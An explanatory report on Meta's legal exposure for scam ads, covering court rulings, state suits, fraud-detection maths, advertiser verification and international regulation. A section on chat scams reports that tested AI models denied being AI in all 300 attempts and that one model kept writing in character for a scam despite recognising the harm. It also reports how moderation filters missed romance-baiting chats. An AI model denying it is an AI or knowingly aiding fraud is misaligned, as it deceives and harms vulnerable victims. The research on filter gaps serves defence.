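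The Bouck investors say the scheme cost them more than $300 million. Their case relied on three Meta tools, which *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says* (Tushnet, 2026) describes. Flexible Format chooses which of an advertiser's images to show, and where. Dynamic Creative combines the advertiser's images, text and buttons into different versions for different viewers. Advantage+ Creative uses generative AI to write new text and alter images.

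Seeborg reasoned that if Advantage+ Creative wrote some of the false statements, Meta created those words, even though a scammer's request had inspired them. He cited the phrase "steady weekly income," which Meta's software offered Horwitz, the Reuters reporter, for his test ad. This example shows what the tool can do, but not that it wrote anything the investors saw. The investors alleged that scammers had used Meta's tools to vary ads impersonating Savita Subramanian, a Bank of America strategist, and a judge must accept such allegations as true when deciding whether to dismiss a case. At trial, the investors would have needed Meta's records to separate its words from the scammers'.

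In Suddeth, the two advisers argued that Meta's algorithms had amplified the ads. Seeborg held that Section 230 barred this claim, because the scammers alone had chosen to use the advisers' faces and invent their endorsements. He called Meta's tools "content neutral on their own", according to *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, on Eric Goldman's blog.

The results differed because the plaintiffs made different allegations. No one had shown that Meta treated the two sets of scammers differently. Eslinger (2026), in *Meta Gets Class Suit Over Scam Investment Ads Axed, For Now*, notes that the advisers had not alleged that Meta helped create the ads. They later dropped their claims about ads and conceded that the impersonation happened only in encrypted WhatsApp chats, which Meta called "fatal" to the case, according to The Next Web's *Meta invokes Section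 230 to kill a fake-investment-ad lawsuit* (2026). At a hearing in August 2026, Seeborg described Meta's arguments for dismissal as "very compelling", according to Law360's *Meta Nears Ax Of Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Facebook Ads*.

Together, the two March rulings create more legal risk for the tool that writes an ad than for the system that delivers it. This fits poorly with the evidence on how scams make money. Herley's model shows how much a scammer can gain from finding the rare people who will pay, while experiments suggest that the gains from a better message can be modest. A platform could considerably reduce its legal risk by switching off its text generator for investment ads, and still find audiences for the same scams.

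### Can an automated review know that an ad is false?

Plaintiffs who get past Section 230 must still prove their claims. To prove that Meta aided and abetted fraud under California law, the Bouck investors had to show that it knew of the fraud and substantially helped it. Meta replied that knowing about fraud on its platforms in general is different from knowing about this fraud. Seeborg agreed with the principle, but thought these ads were so absurd that a jury could infer that Meta knew about the fraud if the ads had passed its review.

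One ad promised 95% accuracy and daily returns of 30% to 40%. At 30% a day, $1,000 would grow to about $190,000 in 20 trading days. Meta pointed out that software, not a person, had reviewed the ads. Seeborg found that reply "confounding", since Meta had chosen to use software.

Tushnet objects that this penalizes a company for having automated review, since Meta "saw" the ad only because it reviewed ads at all. She also notes that victims will find it harder to show they reasonably believed the ad if anyone who glanced at it should have known it was false. Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, complains that the judge did not properly examine the question of when a machine knows something before settling it.

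These are good objections to inferring knowledge from an ad's passing routine review. They are weaker where Meta has charged an advertiser a penalty bid, because the charge is a record that Meta suspected that particular advertiser. A plaintiff who could link the ad that cheated them to such a record would have much better evidence than the absurdity of the ad, though evidence that Meta suspected the advertiser would still not prove that it knew.

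### How the Bouck case ended

On June 11, 2026, Seeborg dismissed Bouck under the Securities Litigation Uniform Standards Act of 1998. This law blocks many class actions that use state law to sue over false statements connected with buying or selling listed securities. The investors had overcome Meta's Section 230 defense by arguing that Meta helped make the false statements. Meta then argued that this claim made the suit a securities case, and Seeborg agreed.

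The investors answered that the ads had only led them to the chat groups and were not material to their decision to buy the stock. Seeborg thought they were "trying to have it both ways". He reasoned that securities law barred the claims if the ads mattered to the purchase, and that the claims failed anyway if they didn't. On July 17, another federal judge in the same district followed this reasoning and dismissed two similar suits, with alleged losses of nearly $30 million, according to Law360's *Meta Slips Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Scam Ads, For Now*. The investors could try federal securities claims, but Goldman doubts that they will, because those claims are hard to plead and it is even harder to hold Meta liable under them.

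The obstacle applies only to this type of fraud. A fake shop or dating service sells no securities, so a victim could still use the March reasoning if they could show that Meta's AI wrote the false promise. But other judges don't have to accept that reasoning. Goldman told American Banker that he considers both Forrest and Bouck outliers, and that the Ninth Circuit keeps rejecting attempts to get around Section 230 by pointing to algorithms.

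### Santa Clara County's complaint

On May 11, 2026, Santa Clara County sued Meta in state court on behalf of the people of California. The County of Santa Clara's *Complaint for Violations of the False Advertising Law* (2026) rests on California's laws against false advertising and unfair competition. The county wants a court order to stop the alleged practices, repayment, and civil penalties.

The county's allegations about Meta's help in designing ads go beyond those in Bouck. The county cites product pages on which Meta offers up to five AI-written versions of an ad's text and headline, some built around different "personas". It also cites Meta's statement in December 2024 that more than a million advertisers had used its generative tools to make over 15 million ads in a month. According to the county, Meta warns in its terms that the output may be misleading and disclaims liability for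 it, yet claims ownership rights over it. If so, the terms would help the county's argument that Meta is partly the author of the ads.

The county describes software that narrows tens of millions of ads to a few thousand candidates for each person, which larger models then rank. It cites the leaked finding that people who click on scam ads are shown more of them, and concludes that Meta steers scams to "the most vulnerable victims".

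However, a click on a scam ad is an imperfect sign of vulnerability, and the audit by Ali and colleagues found no statistically significant age gap for deceptive ads alone. This part of the complaint also resembles the amplification claim that failed in Suddeth, although a California state court does not have to follow Seeborg.

The county also objects to the companies that help advertisers buy and manage ads. Meta's directory listed more than 2,000 of these "business partners" as vetted experts, and the county alleges that some openly offered services for banned ads. Meta took the directory down after Horwitz asked about it. Because Meta itself vouched for the partners, this allegation is harder to dismiss as a complaint about other people's content.

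A court can check some of Meta's public statements against the company's records. In January 2025, Zuckerberg listed fraud and scams among the "high-severity" violations that Meta would keep focusing on, while internal documents reportedly rated scam ads "low severity". Meta's website also promises to remove content that breaks its rules "as soon as we become aware of it", which a court can compare with records of advertisers who stayed on the platform after repeated strikes. Meta's claim to fight scams "aggressively" would be harder to prove false because the word is vague.

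Another theory treats Meta's scam prevention and its advertising system as two defective products. The alleged defects include the penalty bid and the failure to check every advertiser's identity. Under this theory, the county can challenge Meta's design choices without relying on any single ad, but Meta can answer that deciding which ads to accept is what publishers do.

The complaint is weak as independent evidence. The county's lawyers based it on their own investigation and public documents, but they rely heavily on the Reuters reports for Meta's internal conduct, so the complaint repeats the leaked estimates more than it confirms them. The county alleges only "on information and belief" that Meta can adjust the flow of scam ads to hit revenue targets, meaning the county thinks this is true but hasn't yet shown direct proof.

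Some publicity for the case is also less precise than the complaint. Bernstein Litowitz Berger & Grossmann's *Santa Clara County Counsel Files Landmark Civil Prosecution Taking On Meta’s Role* (2026), an announcement by one of the county's outside law firms, links Meta to more than $2.5 billion in Californian losses in 2024. The complaint gives that figure as Californians' reported losses to all types of online crime.

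Meta says the suit relies on reporting that "distorts our motives", according to Quartz (2026), and has promised to fight it.

### Rhode Island and the other public suits

Rhode Island's attorney general, Peter Neronha, sued Meta in state court on October 22, 2026, under the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act. In his office's *Attorney General Neronha sues Meta for fraudulent advertisements*, he alleges that Meta helped "create, refine, and distribute" ads for fake investments, false Medicare offers and dangerous health products. He alleges that Meta's design assistance, audience selection, targeting, optimization, delivery and analytics let scammers find people likely to respond and solicit them repeatedly.

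Neronha also alleges that Meta "knowingly and intentionally" used account data to help advertisers target vulnerable people, a stronger claim about intent than the leaked documents support. As reported, the documents show that staff knew about the effect of clicks, but not that Meta decided to seek out vulnerable people. This difference may matter less than it would in a criminal trial, because a state can often prove a deceptive practice without proving an intent to defraud.

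Rhode Island was the first state to bring such a case, but the US Virgin Islands, a territory, had already sued Meta in December 2025 over both scam ads and harm to children. The Consumer Federation of America is suing Meta separately in a Washington, DC court. In June 2026, Meta asked that court to dismiss the case, arguing among other things that Facebook's terms of service prevent the group from suing there. *Meta's Response to CFA's Lawsuit* (Winters, 2026) describes this request from the plaintiff's side.

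The courts have not yet decided whether the allegations in the Santa Clara and Rhode Island cases are true. In June 2026, Meta won a Section 230 ruling on fraudulent ads in an unrelated federal case in Baltimore. MediaPost's *Meta Prevails In Battle Over Scam Real Estate Ads* reports that two owners of a real estate company sued because scammers had broken into vacant houses, changed the locks and advertised the houses on Facebook and Instagram. The plaintiffs argued that Meta should have checked who owned the properties. According to *Section 230 Applies to Scammy Ads*, also on Eric Goldman's blog, the same judge had rejected an earlier suit by one of them over ads for counterfeit coins because a platform's safeguards against bad ads are part of its editorial role. That reasoning would help Meta more against the claim that it did too little to stop scam ads than against the claims that it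 wrote ads or misled the public about its own conduct.

Section 230 would not block a federal prosecution. Federal prosecutors in Illinois have charged seven people in China over the stock scheme at issue in Bouck, but those charges are against the alleged operators, not Meta. In November 2025, US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the securities regulator to investigate Meta's income from scam ads. Both agencies enforce civil law, so an investigation by either would not be criminal.

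### Rytr and tools with lawful uses

The FTC had already tried to hold the maker of a writing tool liable for text its users could generate. Rytr sold subscriptions to an AI service that drafted emails, articles and other text, including customer reviews. In September 2024, the FTC alleged that a user could enter a few words and receive a detailed review with specifics the user never supplied, and that some subscribers had generated thousands of such reviews. The commission argued that Rytr gave others the means to deceive and that offering the review feature was itself an unfair practice.

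Rytr settled without admitting wrongdoing, and the final order in December 2024 barred it from selling any service for generating reviews. Two of the five commissioners dissented. They argued that people could use the tool to draft honest reviews and that the FTC had not shown that anyone had posted a false one written with it. A year later, under new leadership, the FTC set the order aside. It concluded that the complaint had not established a violation and that the order burdened AI innovation without good reason.

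The reversal followed a change of administration and a White House instruction to review such orders, so it was not a neutral judgment of the legal theory. Still, the dissenters had identified a real gap, since Rytr supplied text and might never learn how a subscriber used it. Meta, by contrast, can write an ad, choose its audience, take payment each time it runs and record who responds. A rule that covered Rytr would also cover almost any general writing assistant, but a rule aimed at Meta's combination of services could be much narrower.

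### The argument over liability

The case for making platforms liable is that they can profit from a scam ad while the victim bears the loss. In the United States, a person who is tricked into authorizing a payment usually has little right to a refund. Unlike the victim, the platform can inspect the ad and the advertiser's history beforehand. If it had to cover some of the losses, blocking a suspected scammer could save it money instead of only costing it revenue. A fixed fine has a weaker effect because the company can treat it as a business expense, as Meta's staff reportedly did.

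Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, lawyers who criticize the Bouck ruling, reply that a generative tool works the same way whatever its user intends. They worry most about the difference between helping to create an ad and creating it. A plaintiff suing a helper generally has to prove knowledge, while a creator can be directly liable for false advertising under federal law without any intent to deceive.

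If an honest vitamin seller asks the platform's tool for livelier wording and the tool adds "clinically proven", the platform could be liable under the creator theory, although neither it nor the seller meant to mislead anyone. The platform might respond by withdrawing the tool from small advertisers, who can't afford copywriters, and keeping it for large brands with legal departments. Scammers could switch to another text generator and still buy the same audience from Meta.

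That is a serious drawback, but it is mainly an argument against liability for offering the tool, and it is weaker once a platform has specific reasons to distrust a customer. Epsilon's admissions concerned sales to particular clients whom employees knew to be frauds, so they did not make response models unlawful. A similar rule could make an ad platform liable if it keeps writing, testing or delivering ads for an advertiser after its own records give it strong grounds to believe that the advertiser is a fraud. The vitamin seller would keep the tool, and the platform would have a reason to act on its fraud scores. But the platform would also have a reason to stop keeping those scores, unless the law required it to check its advertisers, as some countries now do.

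## Which provider controls can tell fraud from marketing

How strong a provider's grounds should be before it acts against a customer depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Let p be the probability that an advertiser is a fraudster, H the harm a fraudster does by staying, and B the harm of banning an honest advertiser. A ban does less expected harm than waiting when

**p·H > (1 − p)·B**

which is the same as p > B/(B + H). Meta's reported threshold of 95% fits this rule only if B is 19 times H.

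That ratio is hard to defend if H includes victims' losses. Suppose a wrongful ban costs an honest shop $5,000 in lost profit. A 95% threshold would be right only if the average fraudster who stayed did about $260 of harm. If the average fraudster took $20,000, the right threshold would be 20%. But the platform doesn't bear the victims' losses, and it gives up revenue whenever it bans a paying customer, honest or not. So a threshold that makes sense for the platform can be far too high for everyone else.

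Unreliable scores would be a better reason for caution. If only 60% of the advertisers that the software scores at 95% are fraudsters, a ban at that score does more damage than the formula predicts. A platform can check the scores by investigating a random sample of advertisers at each score.

### False alarms among a million advertisers

When fraudsters are a small minority, even a fairly accurate detector can flag more honest advertisers than dishonest ones. If 1% of a million advertisers were fraudsters, software that flagged 90% of the fraudsters and 1% of the honest advertisers would flag 9,000 fraudsters and 9,900 honest advertisers.

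| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudsters | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Honest advertisers | 9,900 | 980,100 |

A flagged advertiser has a 48% chance of being a fraudster. To raise that to 95%, the software would have to flag no more than about one in 2,100 honest advertisers.

The same software's flags are much more reliable where fraud is common, as it seems to be among new advertisers. In 2022, Meta's staff found that 70% of newly active advertisers were promoting scams, illicit goods or "low quality" products, according to Horwitz. Stone, Meta's spokesman, replied that the company routinely disables such accounts, some on the day they open. If just 20% of new advertisers were fraudsters, a flag from the software in the example would mean a 96% chance of fraud.

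A provider needs less certainty to justify a milder measure than to justify a ban. Suppose an identity check costs an honest advertiser $50 in fees and delay, and prevents a quarter of the $20,000 in harm a fraudster would cause. The check is then worth requiring from any advertiser with more than about a 1% chance of being a fraudster.

### What the messages reveal

Content filters classify a message by its words. Gressel and colleagues tested three that developers can add to a chatbot: Meta's Llama Guard 3, OpenAI's Moderation API and Google's Perspective. They couldn't ethically send real romance-baiting chats to outside companies, so they generated 250 simulated ones with GPT-4.1, each covering a week of first contact and trust-building. Three experts on these scams reviewed a random 40% of the chats.

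The researchers also generated 250 examples each of tax scams, overpayment scams (in which a buyer pretends to have paid too much and demands the difference) and ordinary conversation. They counted a conversation as flagged if the filter flagged any message in it.

| Conversations flagged | Llama Guard 3 | OpenAI Moderation | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax scams | 97.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Overpayment scams | 75.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
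| Romance-baiting | 2.0% | 18.8% | 1.6% |
| Ordinary chats | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

Even the low figures for romance-baiting overstate detection. The researchers inspected the flagged conversations and found that every flag was a false alarm, so they put the detection rate at 0.0%. In one case, a filter mistook an affectionate remark about someone's awkwardness for harassment. The conversations ran to between 210 and 350 turns, which gave the filters many chances to make such mistakes. The 47 conversations that OpenAI's filter flagged could reflect as little as one error per 1,500 turns.

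The test results reflect the design of these products more than the limits of what software could detect. OpenAI's filter and Perspective mainly check for toxic language, so they missed the tax scams as well. Llama Guard has a category for non-violent crime and caught nearly all the tax scams, which are full of threats and urgent demands. It had little to detect in the romance-baiting chats because each message looked harmless.

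Gressel and colleagues propose detectors that follow a whole conversation and look for patterns such as unusually fast intimacy followed by talk of money. Current models may well be able to do this. In Anthropic's dating-app case, the model's reasoning sometimes identified the harm, though its replies stayed in character. But scam compounds hand victims to senior staff for the final stage, so an AI company whose model wrote only the friendly messages might never see the messages about money.

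False alarms would be a problem here too. Llama Guard flagged one of 250 ordinary chats, so its true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 2%. At that rate, a service with a million chats a day would get about 20,000 false alarms daily.

A whole account gives a provider stronger evidence than a single chat. Suppose a detector flags half of all scam chats and one ordinary chat in 250. A scammer's account with 100 chats would get about 50 flags, while most honest accounts of the same size would get none. The difference would be smaller for an honest dating service, because its chats are similar and would tend to trigger the same mistakes.

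Another possible safeguard is for a model to say that it is an AI when asked. Gressel and colleagues put five plainly worded questions to GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7, 20 times each. None of the models disclosed that it was an AI in any of the 300 attempts. In the week-long experiment, one participant became suspicious and asked their partner about using AI, then believed the denial. Later models may disclose this more often, but disclosure would protect people only from automated chats, not from a worker in a compound who pastes in a reply that ChatGPT drafted.

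### Who the advertiser is

Advertiser verification checks who an advertiser is before its ads may run. The check doesn't depend on what the ads say. Google began phasing it in for all advertisers in 2020 and said in 2025 that it had verified more than 90% of them.

Meta moved more slowly. According to Horwitz, its staff believed that it could verify all advertisers in any country in under six weeks, at a total cost of about $2 billion. They also estimated that blocking unverified advertisers could reduce revenue by up to 4.8%, or about $7.9 billion based on 2024 revenue. Meta decided to verify all advertisers only where the law required it.

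Meta's tests found that verification immediately reduced scam ads by as much as 29% in the places where those laws required it, including Taiwan and Singapore. In Horwitz's own experiment, Meta's system would not let him aim his fake investment ads at either place, but it ran them in the United States, Europe, India and Brazil.

Much of the fraud moved to other countries. Scammers often buy ads in several countries at once, so when Meta blocks an unverified advertiser in Taiwan, Meta's software automatically spends the money on showing the ads elsewhere. Meta's staff wrote that the revenue was "redistributed/rerouted to the remaining target countries" and that the harm would move too. They concluded that only global enforcement would prevent this. The 29% reduction was therefore local, and the worldwide reduction was probably smaller.

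Taiwan's digital ministry reports much larger improvements, saying that stricter rules cut investment scam ads by 96% and impersonation scam ads by 94% in about a year. Besides requiring verification, Taiwan scans Meta's ads with its own AI system and runs a public reporting portal. Meta's staff found that unverified advertisers in Taiwan produced twice as much problematic advertising as verified ones. If that refers to total volume, blocking every unverified advertiser would still leave a third of that advertising, so verification alone probably can't explain a 96% drop.

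Verifying an advertiser's identity doesn't establish that its business is honest. In 2024, advertising agencies in China that Meta had newly verified were selling ads at a rate of $240 million a year, and half of those ads broke Meta's rules. Consultants hired by Meta also found that fraudulent advertisers in China used AI to produce fake documents. Some deceptions should be easier to catch. Beijing Tengze, one of Meta's 200 largest advertisers, listed an address that Reuters found did not exist when it tried to visit.

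Checking for a license is a stronger test than checking a name because it shows whether a regulator allows the advertiser to sell the product. Since 2021, Google has required companies advertising financial services in the UK to show that the Financial Conduct Authority has authorized them or that they are exempt. This rule should stop a fake broker that openly advertises investments. It is less useful against an ad that looks like a celebrity news story and mentions investing only on a later page, and it does not cover fake shops.

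Stone said that verified advertisers brought in 70% of Meta's revenue by late 2025. Haberler's *Meta reklamverenlerin yüzde 90'ını doğrulamayı hedefliyor* (2026) reports that Meta had verified half of its advertisers by November 2026 and was aiming for 90%. Both figures can be true if large advertisers were more likely to have been verified. The unverified half would then be mostly small businesses, along with many of the scammers who open new accounts after a ban.

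AI companies could also check their customers' identities, which would make it harder for a banned operation to return under another name. But checking the operator of the Telegram romance-scam bot would not have identified the people who used it to write to victims. A voice-cloning company also needs to check the identity of the person whose voice is uploaded, because a customer with a genuine passport can still upload someone else's voice.

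### How the account behaves

Account monitoring tracks what a customer does over time, including past violations and links to other accounts. This is an advantage because a scammer needs longer to build a new account history than to rewrite an ad, which takes seconds.

That history helps only if the platform acts on it. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta ran at least 11,000 ads for AI nudifiers this year*, found that many of the ads came from repeat offenders who were easy to detect. Nudifiers are apps that make fake nude images of real people, so the audit didn't measure fraud, but catching repeat offenders requires much the same monitoring in both cases.

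Courington (2026), in *6 tips to stay safe online and spot modern advertising scams*, reports that in 2025 Google blocked over 99% of policy-violating ads before anyone saw them. This suggests that Google acts early on the violations it recognizes, but the rate doesn't measure how many it missed, because Google can count only the ones it finds. If Google found 1,000 violating ads, blocked 990 before anyone saw them and missed another 1,000 entirely, the rate would still be 99%.

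Closing accounts can also push fraud into other accounts. When Meta's staff proposed shutting some of the worst Chinese accounts in 2025, they predicted that the advertisers would soon switch to others and wrote that "it's likely the revenue will return". Meta had begun paying lower commissions to agencies that brought in too many bad ads. This could discourage an agency from moving a client to a new account, but Horwitz found little sign that it had changed many agencies' behavior.

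A platform could also restrict new advertisers until they have a track record. If it limited them to $50 a day for the first 30 days, a new account could spend $1,500 in that time, enough to show its ads 150,000 times at $10 per thousand showings. Many small shops would never notice the limit, though a company launching a product with a $20,000 campaign would have to wait or apply for an exemption. A fake shop's customers would have time to complain about missing parcels before the shop could spend more. Victims of romance baiting might not suspect anything for months, so the limit could end before they complained.

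The limit would do little without verification, because a scammer could open 20 accounts and spend $1,000 a day. Scammers could also buy or hijack established accounts, which would not have the limit.

Alternatively, the platform could sell ads to new advertisers without using their early conversions to find similar people. In the earlier example based on Herley's model, less accurate targeting nearly halved profit when conversation was expensive but barely reduced it when conversation was cheap. This control would therefore do much more harm to an operation that pays people to chat than to one that has automated its chats. Honest new businesses would also pay more to find their first customers.

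### What happens to the people who pay

Complaints and refunds are the best available signal of whether buyers got what the seller promised. A platform could include them in its ad auction by deducting an amount for each complaint it expects an ad to cause.

In the earlier example, the honest shop can bid $0.20 to show an ad to a person with a 1% chance of buying, and the fake shop can bid $0.70. Suppose 2% of the honest shop's buyers complain, compared with 40% of the fake shop's.

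| Deduction per expected complaint | Honest shop's value | Fake shop's value | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0.20 | $0.70 | Fake shop |
| $50 | $0.19 | $0.50 | Fake shop |
| $150 | $0.17 | $0.10 | Honest shop |

A small deduction still leaves the fake shop ahead because it starts with a large advantage. The larger deduction puts the honest shop ahead but also lowers the honest shop's value in the auction by 15%. Competitors would also have a reason to file false complaints, so refunds confirmed by a bank or card company would be better evidence than clicks on a "report" button.

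Meta already has some of this information. In 2025, an employee began circulating a weekly report on the "Scammiest Scammer", the advertiser with the most user complaints about scams. Horwitz checked five accounts named in one report and found two still active more than six months later. Meta removed both after he asked.

Providers can also overlook complaints about unpaid posts. Scammers took over the Facebook account of a Canadian air force recruiter and used it to promote a cryptocurrency scheme to her friends. She estimated that Meta received more than 100 reports. About a month later, a former colleague told her that he had lost C$40,000. At least four other military colleagues had lost money by the time Meta took the account down. The useful signals were the sudden change in the account's posts and the number of reports. An identity check would not have helped, because the account was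 hers.

### Evidence from other firms

An ad platform may see the ad, a messaging service the chat, an AI company the drafts and a bank the payment. Their combined evidence can justify action even when none of them is certain alone. Suppose a platform thinks an advertiser has a 50% chance of being a fraudster. The advertiser's bank then reports a pattern of refunds that is 20 times as common among fraudsters as among honest sellers. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, the probability of fraud rises to 95%, which meets Meta's threshold.

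In July 2026, for example, OpenAI announced that it had banned a network of ChatGPT accounts that it linked to Cambodia. It found the network after a lead from WhatsApp, which could see part of the activity on its own service. OpenAI then passed further indicators to other companies and the authorities. It says the network may have interacted with hundreds of targets.

The case shows that a shared lead can uncover accounts on another service, but it doesn't show whether fewer people lost money. Measuring losses would take follow-up data from WhatsApp or the banks. OpenAI took steps to make it harder for the scammers to return, but doesn't say how many did or whether they moved to another model.

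If platforms don't share information about the advertisers they ban, an advertiser banned from one can try the next. The US nonprofit Check My Ads says this happens because there is no standard verification process (*Check My Ads Launches Campaign Pressing Platforms to Curb Online Scams*, 2026). It wants US states to require identity checks before any ad can run.

But sharing also makes mistakes more harmful. If one platform wrongly bans an honest shop, the shop can advertise elsewhere, but a false warning sent to every platform and bank could cut off its customers and payments at once. In the formula, sharing raises both p and B. A firm that receives a warning should therefore treat it as a reason to investigate, and the accused business needs a way to correct the record with everyone who received the warning.

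### Laws that shift the cost to providers

Governments have taken different approaches to who must act and who pays when fraud gets through.

| Place | What providers must do | Who pays for failures | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Platforms verify all advertisers | Platforms, through fines | In force; Meta fined in 2025 |
| Singapore | Platforms verify advertisers | Platforms face enforcement action | In force; the government planned to widen it in December 2025 |
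| EU, Digital Services Act | Large platforms assess and reduce the risk of scam ads | Platforms, through fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover | Preliminary finding against Meta in December 2026 |
| EU, Payment Services Regulation | Payment firms prevent fraud; platforms act on warnings | Payment firms first, then platforms that ignored warnings | Final vote listed for December 14, 2026 |
| UK | Payment firms refund victims of many bank-transfer scams | The sending and receiving firms | In force since October 2024 |
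| Australia | Banks, phone companies and platforms take steps against scams | Firms that fail in their duties | Parliament passed the framework in February 2025 |

The clearest evidence that a platform changed its conduct comes from Taiwan. Regulators first asked Meta to verify only financial advertisers, and Meta asked for more time. They then demanded that it verify all advertisers and threatened a fine of $180,000 for each unverified scam ad, according to Horwitz. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed the company's total profit in Taiwan, and Meta rushed to comply. It paid only about $590,000 for four violations in 2025, so the threat of larger fines seems to have influenced Meta more than the fines it paid.

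If a platform treats a $180,000 fine as H in the ban formula and a wrongful ban costs it $5,000, its best threshold falls to 2.7%. A platform that applied this threshold to every suspicious advertiser would ban many honest ones. Taiwan's rule limits this danger because the fine applies to scam ads from unverified advertisers, so a platform can avoid the fine by checking identities instead of banning on suspicion.

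Singapore's government was still unhappy with Meta at the end of 2025. Its police had reported in February 2024 that more than 90% of social media fraud victims there encountered the scam on Facebook or Instagram. After Horwitz's questions, officials said they would broaden the existing measures, including requirements to use facial recognition against ads that impersonate public figures. Hong Kong chose a voluntary charter instead, and a Meta lobbyist told colleagues that its final wording contained no new commitments.

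On December 3, 2026, the European Commission announced its preliminary finding that Meta had neither properly assessed the risk of scam ads nor taken adequate steps against it (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The Commission criticized Meta's detection of fake accounts that post large numbers of ads and its tools for reporting them. It suggested verifying advertisers, training reviewers better and exchanging warnings with banks. Meta "firmly" rejected the findings (Bot Mutiny, *EU Says Meta Failed to Stop Scam Ads on Facebook, Instagram*, 2026) and can still contest them.

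If the Commission confirms its view, it could fine Meta up to about $11.8 billion, based on Meta's 2025 ad revenue alone. Meta's staff had expected penalties of $1 billion, which is far less. But the fine would depend on how serious the breach was and how long it lasted, and the maximum is a poor guide to what the Commission will impose.

Under the EU agreement described in the European Parliament's *Payment services deal*, a bank must refund a customer if a scammer posing as bank staff tricked them into approving a payment and the customer reports the fraud. If someone had warned an online platform about the fraudulent content and the platform left it up, the bank can claim the money back from the platform. Financial advertisers must also show very large platforms and search engines that they have permission to offer their services.

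This liability is narrow because the refund rule covers only people deceived by someone posing as their bank. It would not cover a person who sends savings to a fake investment adviser. The bank may still have to pay if its own fraud prevention was inadequate, but otherwise there may be no refund for it to reclaim from the platform. The warning requirement limits the platform's liability further, because some scam ads will disappear before anyone can report them. Auer and colleagues found that many ran for less than a day.

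The law will also take time to have any effect. *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026) reports that the Council, which represents the member states, adopted its position on October 29, 2026, by 27 votes to 0. The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026) reports that a parliamentary committee approved the text on December 1 and that the rules will apply 21 months after the law enters into force. They will probably start to apply in the second half of 2028.

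The UK requires payment firms to refund many people whom scammers trick into making a bank transfer, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving firms normally split the cost, which gives both a reason to question suspicious payments. A platform that showed the scam ad doesn't contribute. According to Horwitz, a British regulator found that Meta's products were involved in 54% of payment scam losses in 2023.

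Australia's framework lets the government set duties for banks, phone companies and digital platforms. A regulator can therefore hold a platform responsible for its own failures without waiting for a bank to pay a refund.

Making platforms liable for users' scam losses would strengthen the financial case for verification, but might not be enough to justify it. Meta's staff estimated that such liability in Europe and Britain could cost the company up to $9.3 billion. If verification reduced that maximum by 29%, Meta would save about $2.7 billion. That is more than the $2 billion cost of introducing universal verification, but much less than that cost and the maximum loss of revenue combined.

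### Objections and ways around the controls

Privacy is a serious objection to several of these controls. Verification requires platforms to collect identity documents, which hackers could steal. Publishing an advertiser's name could endanger someone who sells banned books or campaigns against a government. A platform can reduce these risks by deleting documents after the check and showing users only a business name and country. A loss of privacy may be easier to justify for advertisers than for ordinary users, because advertisers pay to reach strangers.

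That argument doesn't extend to reading private conversations. A detector that follows a whole chat needs weeks of personal messages, most of them from people who have done nothing wrong. WhatsApp can't read encrypted chats, but users can report messages to it. A detector that runs on the user's own phone could warn them without sending the conversation to anyone, although it would have less information about the other person's account.

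Sharing data between firms has practical limits as well as privacy drawbacks. The EU's payment law will require payment firms to exchange fraud data, but IT Finanzmagazin's *Die PSR verlangt Betrugsdatenaustausch, doch in Deutschland fehlt die Koordination* (2026) argues that Germany lacks the coordination to do it.

Delay is likely to be the main burden of verification for small advertisers. A verification company quoted Meta at least $20 per advertiser, which is a tenth of the budget of a shop spending $200, but the shop has to pay it only once. Stone said Meta turned the company down because the company's process took too long, not because of the price. A platform could let new advertisers start with a small budget while it checks them, as long as it also looks for groups of accounts under common control.

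Scammers can pass identity verification with stolen or rented identities. Gressel and colleagues report that compounds often paid $70 to $100 for identity documents to set up social media profiles. If an identity for an ad account cost $100, it would take 20% of the income of a fake shop banned after $500 in sales, but only about 1% of the income of an investment scam that took $9,200 from one victim. Verification therefore hurts small frauds more, and it works better when bans come quickly, because scammers have to buy new identities sooner.

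Scammers can also avoid AI companies' checks by running an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, on their own computers. No provider could then see the conversations or close an account. Gressel and colleagues focused on commercial models because those were the most powerful and scam compounds were already using them. That reason weakens as downloadable models improve, and Czybik and colleagues have already used downloadable models to write personalized phishing emails.

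A scammer who privately hosts a chatbot built on an open-weight model may still need an ad account or many social media profiles to reach people, and eventually a bank account or cryptocurrency wallet to receive money. Providers of those services can act without knowing which model wrote the messages.
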